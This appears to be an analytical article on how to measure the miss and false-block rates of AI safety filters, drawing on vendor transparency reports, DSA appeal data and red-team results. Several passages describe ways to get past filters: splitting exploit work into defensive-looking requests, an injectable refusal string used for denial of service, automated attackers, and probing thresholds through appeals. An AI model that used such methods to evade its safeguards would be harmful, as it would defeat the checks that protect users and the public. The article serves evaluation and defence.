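Two detectors can tend to miss the same requests even if they have nothing in common, because some requests are harder to recognise than others. Suppose 100 of the forbidden requests are obvious and 100 are disguised. Both detectors find all the obvious ones. The filter finds 90 of the disguised ones and the second detector finds 60, with 54 found by both, as chance would predict. In total, the filter finds 190 requests, the second detector finds 160, and 154 are found by both. The estimated total is then about 197, so the auditor would count about 7 misses instead of 10. Estimating each group separately gives the correct total of 100 for each, but an auditor may not know which feature makes a request hard to detect.

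AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. This makes it harder for an auditor to find a second detector that is accurate but doesn't miss the same requests as the filter.

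Using a different type of AI judge doesn't necessarily solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three language models 84 cases that a decision model, a cheaper kind of automated judge, had confidently gotten wrong. The language models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. Adding more models may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. None of these studies tested safety filters, so they don't show how large the effect would be there.

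Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers of this kind on red-team conversations, in which people attacked the system with the vendor's permission. The scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less alike than those of two separate classifiers. But Anthropic's live filter already combines a probe with a classifier, so a second detector for it should probably also use other evidence, such as the account's later activity.

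An auditor who can't show that the two detectors are independent should report how the estimate changes if they aren't. The odds ratio compares the odds that the second detector finds a harmful request the filter blocked with the odds that it finds one the filter missed. It is 1 if the detectors are independent, and higher if they tend to miss the same requests. The auditor can estimate how many harmful requests both detectors missed by assuming independence, then multiply that estimate by several plausible odds ratios to get a range.

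| Assumed odds ratio | Missed by both | All misses by the filter | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 5% |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 6% |
| 5 | 10 | 18 | 9% |
| 20 | 40 | 48 | 20% |

The odds ratio in the example with 158 shared finds is about 20, so the bottom row is not absurd. The auditor can't tell from the traffic which row is right, and so needs a set of forbidden requests whose total number is known in advance.

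### Sealed test cases

Sealed test cases are forbidden requests that the vendor, or an evaluator with its permission, writes in advance and keeps from the people who train the filter. The tester sends them through the live filter and counts how many get through. If the filter passes 20 of 400, its miss rate on the set is 5%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 3.3% to 7.6%. The tester can also run the same cases through the second detector and count how many both systems miss, which gives the auditor a realistic odds ratio for the table.

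Keeping test cases secret matters because a filter can learn to catch those particular cases without getting better at catching similar requests. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers on about 7,000 saved jailbreak attempts, all by people whose work had never gone into the training data. A vendor should likewise retire a test case once its engineers have seen it.

The test should use the same model, settings and API that ordinary customers use, since a laboratory copy of the filter may have a different threshold. Hundreds of dangerous requests from one account could trigger stricter blocking on that account, so the later cases would face a tougher filter than most attackers do. The tester can spread the cases over several accounts, with the vendor's agreement, or test this account-level blocking separately.

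Testers should count model refusals separately. If the filter passes a forbidden request and the model declines it, the filter has made an error, but the user has received nothing dangerous. A filter that also reads answers has no harmful answer to catch in that case. The tester should report both how many forbidden requests the filter passed and how many ended in a harmful answer.

The method's biggest weakness is that somebody chose the cases, so their mix may not match real traffic. Suppose half of the 400 cases are plain requests, of which the filter misses 1%, and half are disguised, of which it misses 9%. The average miss rate is 5%. If 90% of the forbidden requests in real traffic are plain, the real miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 9% = 1.8%. The vendor can estimate the real mix from the forbidden requests it has already found, but that estimate will understate the share of any kind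 of request its detectors are bad at finding.

Public tests show how large such differences can be. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a version of Meta's Llama Guard missed 15% of one collection of violations and 46% of the cases in AgentDojo, a test that plants malicious instructions in material an AI agent reads. Faulkner and colleagues found that three open filters missed 46–59% of unsafe content on average across their public datasets. Researchers built these collections partly to be difficult, and some of the content was outside what the filters were designed to catch, so the figures are not estimates of miss rates on ordinary traffic.

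### Why deployers shouldn't write their own dangerous prompts

A deployer that tests the filter with dangerous requests, such as asking for working ransomware, can break the vendor's terms even if it only wants to see the requests blocked. The vendor can't easily tell such a test from an attack, and it may restrict the account that serves all the deployer's users.

Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests and counts all of them against the customer's rate limits, so a big test could crowd out real users.

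The worst outcome for a deployer that tests the filter with its own harmful prompts is that one gets through. The deployer would then have dangerous instructions in its logs, along with the prompt that produces them, and either could leak. Its staff probably couldn't judge whether the instructions would work, because that takes an expert. A dozen homemade prompts are also too few to estimate the miss rate well. Even if the filter blocked all 12, the true miss rate on such prompts could be as high as 22%.

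A deployer can safely test how its own software responds to a block. Anthropic used to publish a string of characters that always triggered a refusal, so developers could check their code without writing a forbidden prompt. But as Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, anyone who could slip the string into a document or message that Claude would read could halt the application. The string had stopped working by May 2026, and Anthropic's guidance no longer lists it.

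Developers can get the same benefit from a mock response. They copy the documented format of a block, including the `refusal` stop reason and a category, and feed it to their own software without contacting the vendor. This shows whether the product tells the user what happened, removes the blocked turn from the conversation and records the right fields. They should also simulate a block halfway through an answer.

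Test strings and mock responses don't measure an error rate, because the test string was designed to trigger a refusal and the classifier never runs with a mock response. A deployer that finds an apparent miss in its real traffic should report it to the vendor instead of trying variations. Anthropic has a programme for submitting possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

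### Attack tests and ordinary traffic

Vendors publish far more about deliberate attacks on their filters than about misses in everyday use, and the two are easy to confuse. Cunningham and colleagues report that red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours against Anthropic's production-grade system and found one high-risk vulnerability. That success rate of about 0.0005% isn't the filter's miss rate, because the attempts include everything the red-teamers submitted while developing their attacks, and getting only one dangerous answer past the filter would not have counted as a success. The one success was a reusable technique that worked on more than five of eight target questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

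The result is good evidence that broad attacks on this system are hard to develop, but weaker evidence that the system is better than its predecessor. Red-teamers found 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the predecessor. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would yield about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

A filter can do well against skilled attackers and still miss many ordinary forbidden requests, for instance in a language that the red-teamers didn't try. The reverse can also happen. Suppose that, in the hypothetical month, one attacker with a reliable technique had sent 100 more forbidden requests and all had got through. The filter's miss rate would have risen from 5% to 37% (110 of 300 requests) without any change in the filter. If the technique also got past the second detector, capture-recapture would still give an estimated total of 200 forbidden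 requests.

Figures for one known technique are narrower still. Anthropic says that the classifier it trained after the Amazon researchers' report on Fable 5 blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. This shows that the repair worked, but it doesn't measure how the filter handles requests that use other techniques or none. Anthropic also reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This outside judgment is reassuring, but it doesn't include a rate, and Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content.

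Attack tests can still help measure misses. Once a vendor learns of a technique from these tests, it can add examples to its sealed cases and test every new version of the filter on them. It can also search its stored traffic for earlier uses of the technique. Each miss that reviewers confirm raises the lower bound on the total number of misses.

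## Using appeals as evidence of error

An appeal shows the vendor a possible mistake and includes an explanation from someone who knows what the request was for. Appeals are therefore an easy source of cases to label, but a biased one, because few people appeal and those who do aren't typical. Social media platforms have the most experience with this problem, since EU law requires them to accept complaints and publish the outcomes.

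### What social media platforms report

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users two ways to challenge a service's decision to remove a post, make it less visible or suspend an account. Article 17 also requires the service to explain the decision, including the facts behind it, the law or contract term applied, any use of automation, and how to challenge the result. A customer who gets the label `cyber` on a blocked request to Claude receives far less information than this.

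Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, so a platform can't leave the decisions entirely to software. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The user pays little or nothing, but the ruling doesn't bind the platform.

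Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles complaint figures from the largest platforms' own reports for July to December 2025. TikTok fully or partly reversed its decision in 46.2% of 15.4 million complaints, while YouTube did so in 9.6% of 7.0 million. YouTube may make fewer mistakes, its users may file more hopeless complaints, or its reviewers may be harder to persuade. YouTube evidently considers many of the complaints it receives hopeless, since it imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", over 90% of the total for all the platforms.

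The independent bodies' figures depend heavily on which cases they count. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. In most of these cases the platform did not provide the content, so the body ruled for the user by default.

| Cases included | Decisions | For the user | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those where the body reviewed the content | 2,907 | 1,714 | 59% |
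| All, including default rulings | 10,285 | 9,092 | 88% |

Only the 59% reflects anyone's judgement of the content. In Maynard's data, platforms lost 85.5% of the 7,770 out-of-court disputes decided in the second half of 2025, and default rulings probably explain much of that figure too. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports a similar 84.4% for User Rights, the Berlin dispute body where Eder and Russo work. But in cases about restricted content that User Rights expected the platform to supply, it made 66% of its decisions without all the information it needed, and nearly all of those favoured the user.

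### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

In early 2020, Tubefilter (2020) quoted a YouTube spokesman as saying that a very high overturn rate "would suggest we make a lot of errors". YouTube had removed 5.9 million videos in the previous quarter. Uploaders appealed 1.9% of the removals, and YouTube reinstated 22% of the appealed videos, which is roughly 25,000 videos, or 0.4% of all removals. These figures don't show how many of the 98.1% of removals that were not appealed were mistakes.

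The hypothetical month shows how wide the uncertainty is. Suppose users appeal 60 of the 690 blocks, and the vendor overturns 48 and upholds 12. The overturn rate is 48 ÷ 60 = 80%. Even if the vendor decided all 60 correctly, 630 blocks remain unexamined. If all of those were correct, the wrongful share of blocks would be 48 ÷ 690 = 7%. If all of them were wrongful, it would be (48 + 630) ÷ 690 = 98%. With B blocks, A decided appeals and O overturned blocks,

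O ÷ B ≤ wrongful share of blocks ≤ (O + B − A) ÷ B.

The gap between the two limits is (B − A) ÷ B, the share of blocks that nobody appealed. In the example it is 91%. A different overturn rate would move the range up or down but wouldn't narrow it.

The same 80% could come from three very different filters, depending on who appeals.

| Wrongful blocks among the 690 | Wrongful blocks that users appeal | Correct blocks that users appeal | Overturn rate | Wrongful share of blocks |
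|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 48 of 48 (100%) | 12 of 642 (2%) | 80% | 7% |
| 500 | 48 of 500 (10%) | 12 of 190 (6%) | 80% | 72% |
| 678 | 48 of 678 (7%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 80% | 98% |

The month actually had 500 wrongful blocks, so the true share was 72%, not far from the overturn rate of 80%. The two figures are close because wrongly and correctly blocked users happened to appeal at fairly similar rates, which the vendor can't learn from the appeals themselves.

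A platform could also reverse nearly half of the decisions that users appeal and still get most of its decisions right, if users appeal few of them. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* gives a total of 112 million removals for the half-year in which TikTok reversed 46.2% of complaints. Dividing TikTok's 7.1 million reversals by those removals gives 6.4%, but that isn't an error rate either. Users can also complain about suspensions, reduced visibility and rejected reports, so the two numbers cover different decisions.

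### Who appeals

People are more likely to appeal when they have lost something valuable. Users wanted an account back in 44% of the eligible disputes at Appeals Centre Europe, and wanted their own content restored in 16%. Having a request to an AI model blocked is usually a much smaller loss than losing an account. A student whose question about nerve agents triggers the filter can reword it in seconds, and a user who got a decent answer from a fallback model has little reason to complain. If the filter blocks an AI agent's request overnight, perhaps no person ever finds out.

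Users of a deployer's product often don't know which vendor runs the filter, so they complain to the deployer, whose staff have to decide whether to tell the vendor. A large company with a compliance team may forward complaints routinely, but a two-person startup probably won't.

Some people would like to appeal but give up, perhaps because the process is hard to find or use. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* describes the European Commission's preliminary finding that the ways Meta lets users challenge its decisions didn't comply with the law. Other people may worry about the consequences of appealing. For example, a security researcher whose legitimate request looks alarming might not want to draw attention to their account, especially if the vendor can suspend it.

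Organised groups have the opposite effect. In March 2026, a non-profit called Vigilia Tech sent Appeals Centre Europe hundreds of disputes about racist Instagram posts related to one football match. The body ruled against Instagram in all 20 cases it had reviewed. That result shows that Vigilia Tech chose its cases well, but it doesn't measure how often Instagram leaves up racist posts. Likewise, the biology-software company with 300 of the month's 500 wrongful blocks could have filed all 48 successful appeals, leaving the vendor with almost no evidence about its other customers.

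Some users reword a blocked request instead of appealing, and a deployer can look for this. If a similar request from the same user passes two minutes after a block, the block may have been wrongful. The user may equally be an attacker who reworded the request until it passed, so a reviewer still has to read both requests.

Nobody appeals when an AI safety filter misses a harmful request, because the model's answer normally goes only to the person who asked for it. On social media, people who might be hurt by a post can see it, report it, and complain if the platform does nothing. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed more than 2,100 disputes over posts that platforms had left up and disagreed with the platform in 63% of them. An AI vendor that adjusts its filter in response to appeals will hear only reasons to loosen it. Each adjustment may be sensible by itself, but the miss rate could rise for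 months without a complaint.

### Sampling the blocks that nobody appealed

An auditor can fix most of the bias by reviewing a random sample of the unappealed blocks. Suppose reviewers label 120 of the 630 and judge 86 of them, or 72%, wrongful. That suggests about 452 of the 630 were wrongful. Adding the 48 wrongful blocks found through appeals gives about 500 out of 690, or 72%.

The Wilson interval for 86 out of 120 runs from 63% to 79%, or about 397 to 497 of the 630 blocks. After adding 48 to each end, the auditor can estimate that between 65% and 79% of all blocks were wrongful. The appeals alone were consistent with any share from 7% to 98%, so the 120 extra labels removed most of the uncertainty.

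The auditor has to weight the two groups by size instead of pooling them, just as with the categories in a stratified sample. If only 36 of the 120 unappealed blocks had been wrongful, pooling would give (48 + 36) ÷ 180 = 47%, but the right estimate would be (48 + 0.30 × 630) ÷ 690 = 34%.

The same reviewers should also judge both groups, using the same evidence. If the vendor's staff decide the appeals and outside reviewers label the sample, a difference between the groups may only reflect who judged them. The outside reviewers should relabel the 60 appealed blocks, mixed in with the sample, without knowing which ones users appealed or what the vendor decided. They should first see only the blocked text, because appeals usually come with an explanation that unappealed blocks lack. For the label that takes context into account, the auditor can ask the deployer for the same details about both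 groups.

The limits of 7% and 98% assume that the vendor decided every appeal correctly, so they no longer hold if the outside reviewers disagree with its decisions. Suppose the reviewers find that 10 of the 48 overturned blocks were correct and 4 of the 12 upheld ones were wrongful. The appeals then contain 42 wrongful blocks instead of 48. The estimate for the whole month falls by less than one percentage point, because most of it now comes from the random sample.

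### Appeals to AI vendors

Anthropic and OpenAI offer clearer ways to challenge an account restriction than to challenge a single block. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* directs banned users to a form, which they can open only after logging in with the banned account. A member of an organisation that Anthropic has put on hold can click "Request a review". Customers can dispute a warning by email, but an API warning reflects violations across the whole account, so the complaint has to address a pattern of requests.

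The page gives no procedure for appealing a single block. It also doesn't mention the thumbs-down button in Anthropic's apps or the `/feedback` command in Claude Code, which users can use to report a suspected wrongful block. An auditor shouldn't count these reports as appeals unless the vendor reviews the block and records a decision.

When OpenAI restricts access to its cybersecurity models, it tells customers to contact support if they need access back before a seven-day period ends. The time limit affects who appeals, since a company whose product has stopped working will write immediately, but one that can wait a week has little reason to. A review that takes eight days helps neither. OpenAI also runs Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives approved applicants access to its cyber models. A security company that joins may stop filing appeals, so a fall in appeals could mean only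 that the most frequent complainants now get access through the programme.

The DSA does little to fill these gaps. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only certain aspects of Claude.ai, the company's own chat service, and not blocks in deployers' products.

Anthropic does publish counts for account bans. The four rows of the table come, in order, from its *Platform Security* (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), and the January and July editions of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

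| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Overturned | Overturned ÷ appeals | Overturned ÷ bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, and the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. The ratio of appeals to bans stayed at about 3.5%, so a greater willingness to appeal doesn't explain the higher success rate. Anthropic may have banned people less carefully, reviewed appeals more generously, or banned a different mix of users. The counts aren't enough to show which of these happened, partly because they combine bans for misuse with bans for other reasons, such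 as opening an account in an unsupported country.

The 10.6% isn't quite an overturn rate either, because Anthropic reports how many appeals it received, not how many it decided. Anthropic warns on its help page that responses may be slow. If it had decided only 300,000 of the 398,000 appeals by the end of June, the overturn rate would have been 14%. Even if it had decided every appeal correctly, the wrongful share of bans, calculated with the formula for blocks, could be anywhere from 0.4% to 97%.

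None of this measures the filter's errors on individual requests. A ban may follow hundreds of blocks, or it may have nothing to do with the filter. Suppose the vendor in the hypothetical month also decides 40 appeals against bans and overturns one. Combining these with the 60 appeals against blocks would give an overturn rate of 49%, even though the rate is 80% for blocks and 2.5% for bans.

### What to record for each appeal

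A record of each successful appeal is much more useful than a total. In the example below, a company investigating a break-in appealed after the filter blocked its request to analyse the attacker's commands.

| Field | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Request ID | ID from the blocked response | Links the appeal to the log and reveals duplicates |
| Category | `cyber` | Shows which part of the filter draws successful appeals |
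| Requester's reason | "Analysing logs after an intrusion" | Supplies context that the classifier didn't have |
| Decision | Overturned | Gives the numerator of the overturn rate |
| Reason code | Allowed, context missing from text | Separates classifier mistakes from missing information |
| Time taken | 6 days | Shows backlogs and whether the answer came too late |
| Filter changed | No | Shows whether the same request would pass now |

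"Decision" needs more options than "overturned" and "upheld". Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, also uses "invalid". In Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters*, 1 of 153 appeals succeeded, 8 failed, and 144 were invalid because they didn't challenge an earlier decision. The overturn rate is 11% without the invalid appeals and 0.7% with them. An AI vendor would probably use the same label for complaints about model refusals and server errors. "Decision" also needs a "pending" option, because if staff deal with the obvious mistakes first, the overturn rate will be high early in the month and fall as they reach the harder cases.

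Reason codes should show when the vendor reversed a decision without judging whether it was wrong. At User Rights, platforms backed down in 35.8% of completed cases before the body ruled. Some of those reversals were surely admissions of error, but a company might also give in because arguing costs more than restoring a post. An AI vendor should record when it overturns a block as a goodwill gesture, and an auditor should have somebody label the request before counting the block as wrongful.

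The last field matters more for AI filters than for social media. A platform that reverses a removal can put the post back, but overturning a block doesn't bring back the answer, and the classifier may block the same request again the next day. Even on social media, a favourable ruling may change nothing. Eder and colleagues report that content outcomes matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok, but in only about 13% at Meta's platforms. A vendor should record whether it retrained the classifier, moved a threshold, made an exception for one customer or did nothing, and when.

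Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms look for trends in these decisions and use them to adjust thresholds and clarify policies. With reason codes, an AI vendor could do the same. If biology teachers won thirty appeals coded "allowed, clear from text", the vendor would have good reason to retrain the biology classifier. If the code were "allowed, context missing from text", retraining would do little. Before loosening the filter, the vendor should run its sealed test cases on the new version, since appeals can't reveal new misses.

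### How attackers could use appeals

Anthropic acknowledged in June 2026 that "visible safeguards can be probed" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). An appeal could give an attacker a person's view of what the policy allows, which ordinary probing doesn't. A detailed reply such as "the question is fine, but step four asks for too much" would practically show the attacker what to remove.

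Releasing appeal decisions in batches on fixed dates slows this down. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 versions of a request, ordered from harmless to dangerous, and wants to find where reviewers start upholding blocks. If appeals are answered immediately, the attacker can start in the middle and halve the range each time. Ten appeals are enough, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With weekly batches, the attacker can't use one answer to choose the next appeal in the same batch. Ten appeals a week divide the range by at most 11 each time, so the search takes three weeks and up to 30 appeals. If the vendor also limits each account to three appeals a week, the range shrinks by a factor of four each week and the search takes five weeks. An attacker with several accounts could go faster, but near-identical appeals from different accounts would be fairly easy to spot.

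Short reason codes also help because they don't identify the passage that caused the problem. A code such as "Forbidden by policy" is enough for an honest customer to understand the outcome, but an attacker learns little from it beyond the fact that the appeal failed. The vendor can keep the reviewer's full notes for its engineers and auditors.

These measures protect only the information that appeals add. Slowing down appeals doesn't stop the live filter from giving an attacker an immediate answer to every request. Attackers could also appeal many harmless requests that closely resemble dangerous ones, hoping the vendor will loosen the filter in that area. The main protection against this is running the sealed test cases before each change.

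Batching also makes honest customers wait. That may be acceptable for a single block that the user has already worked around, but not for a restriction that shuts down a deployer's whole product. If the restriction lasts seven days, a decision made in a weekly batch could arrive after access has returned. Vendors should decide those appeals individually and quickly. This is less risky than deciding appeals of single blocks individually, because restoring an account reveals much less about which requests the filter blocks.

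## Reading and writing transparency reports

Few customers can label hundreds of blocks or run a second detector, so most judge a filter by the figures its vendor publishes. To interpret a figure, readers need to know what the vendor counted (the numerator), what it divided by (the denominator), which period and traffic it used, how it defined an error, and who did the measuring. Anthropic's figures are useful to practice on because the same number has often appeared with different meanings.

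### Four published rates

| Figure | What Anthropic counted | Basis of comparison | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% (June 2026) | Sessions in which Fable 5's safeguards triggered | All sessions | Available by launch day |
| About 85% fewer (August 2026) | Biology-related fallbacks | The previous biology filter | Anthropic's tests across its own products |
| About 60% fewer (September 2026) | Cybersecurity interventions per session | Fable 5's previous safeguards | Claude Code users |
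| 0.05% (December 2025) | Queries the filter would have refused | All queries | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

None of these is an error rate. Each counts interventions without sorting them into right and wrong, and Anthropic did all the measuring itself.

Anthropic published the 5% figure on the day Fable 5 launched, so it can't be based on public use of the model. The figure is also an upper limit, so the actual rate could be 1% or 4.9%.

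In August, Anthropic applied the 85% reduction to all biology-related fallbacks. Three weeks later, *Made with Fable 5.1*, its announcement of the next model, applied it only to "benign requests related to elementary biology and medical questions". Suppose the old filter caused 1,000 biology fallbacks a week, 800 on harmless elementary questions and 200 on research. An 85% cut to the elementary fallbacks leaves 120, and all 200 research fallbacks remain because those queries still go to a weaker model. The total falls to 320, a drop of 68%. Both claims can be true only if nearly all the fallbacks were on elementary questions.

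The figure had lost another qualification by the time it reached the press. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported that medical or biology questions would have 85% fewer interventions. A drug researcher who read that would expect far fewer interventions but see very little reduction.

*Made with Fable 5.1* gives the 60% figure in two forms. It says that the new safeguards block "60% fewer false positives" and that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Interventions include correct blocks, so the two percentages match only if correct blocks fell by about the same proportion or were too few to matter. Axios kept "per session" and wrote that "some users" could see the reduction, which is closer to Anthropic's claim. A deployer with a customer-service bot on the API isn't a Claude Code user and shouldn't assume that its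 blocks will fall by 60%.

Relative figures also leave out the absolute rate. "60% fewer" could mean a fall from 5% of sessions to 2%, or from 0.05% to 0.02%. A customer who combines several relative figures still can't work out how many blocks to expect. For example, Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), reportedly has about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1. If both reductions used the same unit, traffic and kinds of block, Fable 5.2 would have 0.40 × 0.45 = 18% as many blocks as Fable 5.

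### How 0.38% became a refusal rate

The much-quoted 0.38% figure for the first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which reports it as an increase in refusals. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, Claude refused 0.38% more often with the filter than without it, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. When Cunningham and colleagues described the newer version, they cited 0.38% as the old system's refusal rate on production traffic. Anthropic's summary of their paper again called it an increase, but compared it with the new system's 0.05% and reported an 87% drop.

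The increase in refusals after adding a filter measures something different from the filter's block rate. If a filter blocks 0.5% of conversations and the model would have refused a quarter of those by itself, refusals rise by only about 0.38 percentage points. The increase is a fair measure of what users lose by having the filter, but it understates how often the filter acts.

The units don't match either, because the old figure counts conversations and the new one counts queries. The old figure is also very uncertain. On 5,000 conversations, 0.38% is 19 extra refusals. If Claude had refused 50 conversations without the filter and 69 with it, in separate samples, the 95% interval for the increase would run from about −0.05 to 0.80 percentage points. A fall to 0.05% would be a 94% drop from the top of that range but no drop from the bottom. The newer filter probably blocks less, but the 87%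 figure is far too precise.

Even the 0.05% "refusal" rate counts only hypothetical refusals. Anthropic's summary describes a month of "deployment", but Cunningham and colleagues specify that it was a shadow deployment, so no users were refused. In live use, users might retry refused queries, so the rate per query would probably be somewhat higher.

A vendor may also have chosen its low block rate in advance. When Cunningham and colleagues compared two earlier designs, they set each one's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. This made the comparison fair, since any filter can look harder to break if it blocks more. At that setting, attackers found serious vulnerabilities about half as often in the second design as in the first, but they found only two in the second, too few for a reliable rate. A vendor that advertises a low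 block rate should also publish what the filter catches at the same threshold.

A catch rate is also a percentage of a particular set of attacks. In the 2025 tests, Anthropic sent 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts to Claude, and the filter cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

| Claim | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all attacks that failed | (10,000 − 440) ÷ 10,000 | 95.6% |
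| Share of otherwise successful attacks that the filter stopped | (8,600 − 440) ÷ 8,600 | 94.9% |

Anthropic has published both the share of all attacks that failed and the share that the filter stopped among those Claude didn't stop itself. Both were roughly 95%. They are close here because Claude alone stopped only 14% of the prompts. If Claude had stopped 90% by itself and the filter had stopped half of the rest, the first figure would still have been 95%, but the second would have been 50%.

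### Three ways to get 60% fewer blocks

Blocks can fall because the filter is more accurate, because it is looser, or because the policy forbids less. Suppose that in the month after the hypothetical one, the traffic is the same but blocks fall 60%, from 690 to 276.

| | Forbidden requests | Correct blocks | Wrongful blocks | Misses | Wrongful share of blocks | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
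| Before | 200 | 190 | 500 | 10 | 72% | 5% |
| More accurate filter | 200 | 190 | 86 | 10 | 31% | 5% |
| Looser filter | 200 | 76 | 200 | 124 | 72% | 62% |
| Narrower policy | 80 | 76 | 200 | 4 | 72% | 5% |

In the last row, the vendor has decided to allow searches for flaws in source code. These searches made up 120 of the 200 forbidden requests. The old filter blocked 114 of the 120, along with 300 allowed requests that looked similar. The new filter blocks neither group.

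The looser filter and the narrower policy produce the same 276 blocks, with the same split between right and wrong, so an auditor who labelled every block couldn't tell the two cases apart. The cases differ in the requests that got through, which might include ransomware with the looser filter but are nearly all source-code searches that the vendor has chosen to permit with the narrower policy. The last row would also have 124 misses if judged by the old policy.

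Anthropic has acknowledged that its 60% reduction in September came partly from a policy change that allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, but it didn't publish how large that part was. Calling the whole reduction "fewer false positives" is questionable, because blocking source-code searches was correct under Fable 5's policy. The percentage also depends on which policy is used to judge each month. In the example, wrongful blocks fall from 500 to 200, or 60%, if each month is judged by its own policy, and from 614 to 200, or 67%, if both are judged by the new one.

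Anthropic did address misses for the August biology update. It rewrote the rules behind the classifier, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, retrained the classifier, and verified that it would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. This is more useful than no information about misses, but "generally" could describe a miss rate of either 1% or 10%.

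A vendor can separate the causes by running the old and new filters over the same stored requests and labelling those requests under both policies. This also removes the effect of changing traffic. If the biology-software company with 300 of the month's 500 wrongful blocks switched vendors, blocks would fall by 43% with no change to the filter.

### What the Fable 5.1 system card measures

A system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, usually contains better evidence than the announcement. The Fable 5.1 system card includes separate tests for harmful requests, harmless requests and deliberate attacks.

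For harmful requests, Anthropic reports recall, the share of harmful test examples that the filter flags. The miss rate on the test set is one minus recall. The examples cover prohibited and high-risk uses, and Fable 5.1's filter "fully saturates" the test, meaning that it catches practically everything, so the test is now too easy to show further improvement. The number of examples also limits how low a miss rate the test can establish. If a filter catches all of 300 examples, then by the rule of three, its miss rate on similar requests could still be as high as 1%.

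For requests to find software flaws, Anthropic had a language model grade real traffic that its monitoring probes had picked up. Fable 5.1 blocked less of the defensive work than Fable 5 did, and its small advantage over Claude Opus 5 was probably noise. The sample is weak evidence about misses because it excludes any request that the monitoring probes missed. The live filter's first stage is also a probe, so the sample probably lacks many of the requests that the filter is most likely to miss.

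The test on secure and defensive coding comes closest to measuring a false positive rate. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related sessions on two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and a language model picked out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's, but more than the filters on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. A security team can use that ranking to choose between Claude models, but the rates aren't comparable with the 0.05% for production traffic, because the test covers only security work. If one session in 50 were defensive security work and the filter blocked 5% of those, the blocks would add 0.1 percentage points to the rate across all sessions.

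In the attack tests, the number of errors depends heavily on what counts as an error. Trajectory Labs, a testing company under contract, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce known exploits with Fable 5.1. It reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic's review found that one involved only finding and fixing a flaw, which the policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split the job into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of the ten ended in a working exploit, after a weaker model supplied the critical steps.

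The filter made no mistakes in the 11 cases under Anthropic's policy for single requests. However, four attacks succeeded with some help from Fable 5.1 if we judge whole tasks by the harm done. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as well alone, in which case Fable 5.1 added little harm. Anthropic published enough detail for readers to dispute its count, which they couldn't have done if it had reported only "zero breaks."

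Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran an automated attacker that tried to get useful answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It succeeded on two of the dual-use questions, a rate of 2% (95% Wilson interval about 0.5% to 7%), and on none of the harmful ones, for which the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3%. Reporting only the combined rate, "1% of 200", would be accurate but would leave out that both successes were on dual-use questions.

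Anthropic also uses its own automated attacker, a language model without safety training. The attacker can call the protected model up to 400 times, is told which calls the filter blocked, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A program checks whether the attack achieved its goal, such as encrypting a victim's files. Over eight runs for each model, Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as Fable 5. Together with the test on defensive coding, this is decent evidence that wrongful blocks fell without the filter becoming much easier to defeat. It is weaker evidence of how the filter handles forbidden requests from people who aren't trying to evade it.

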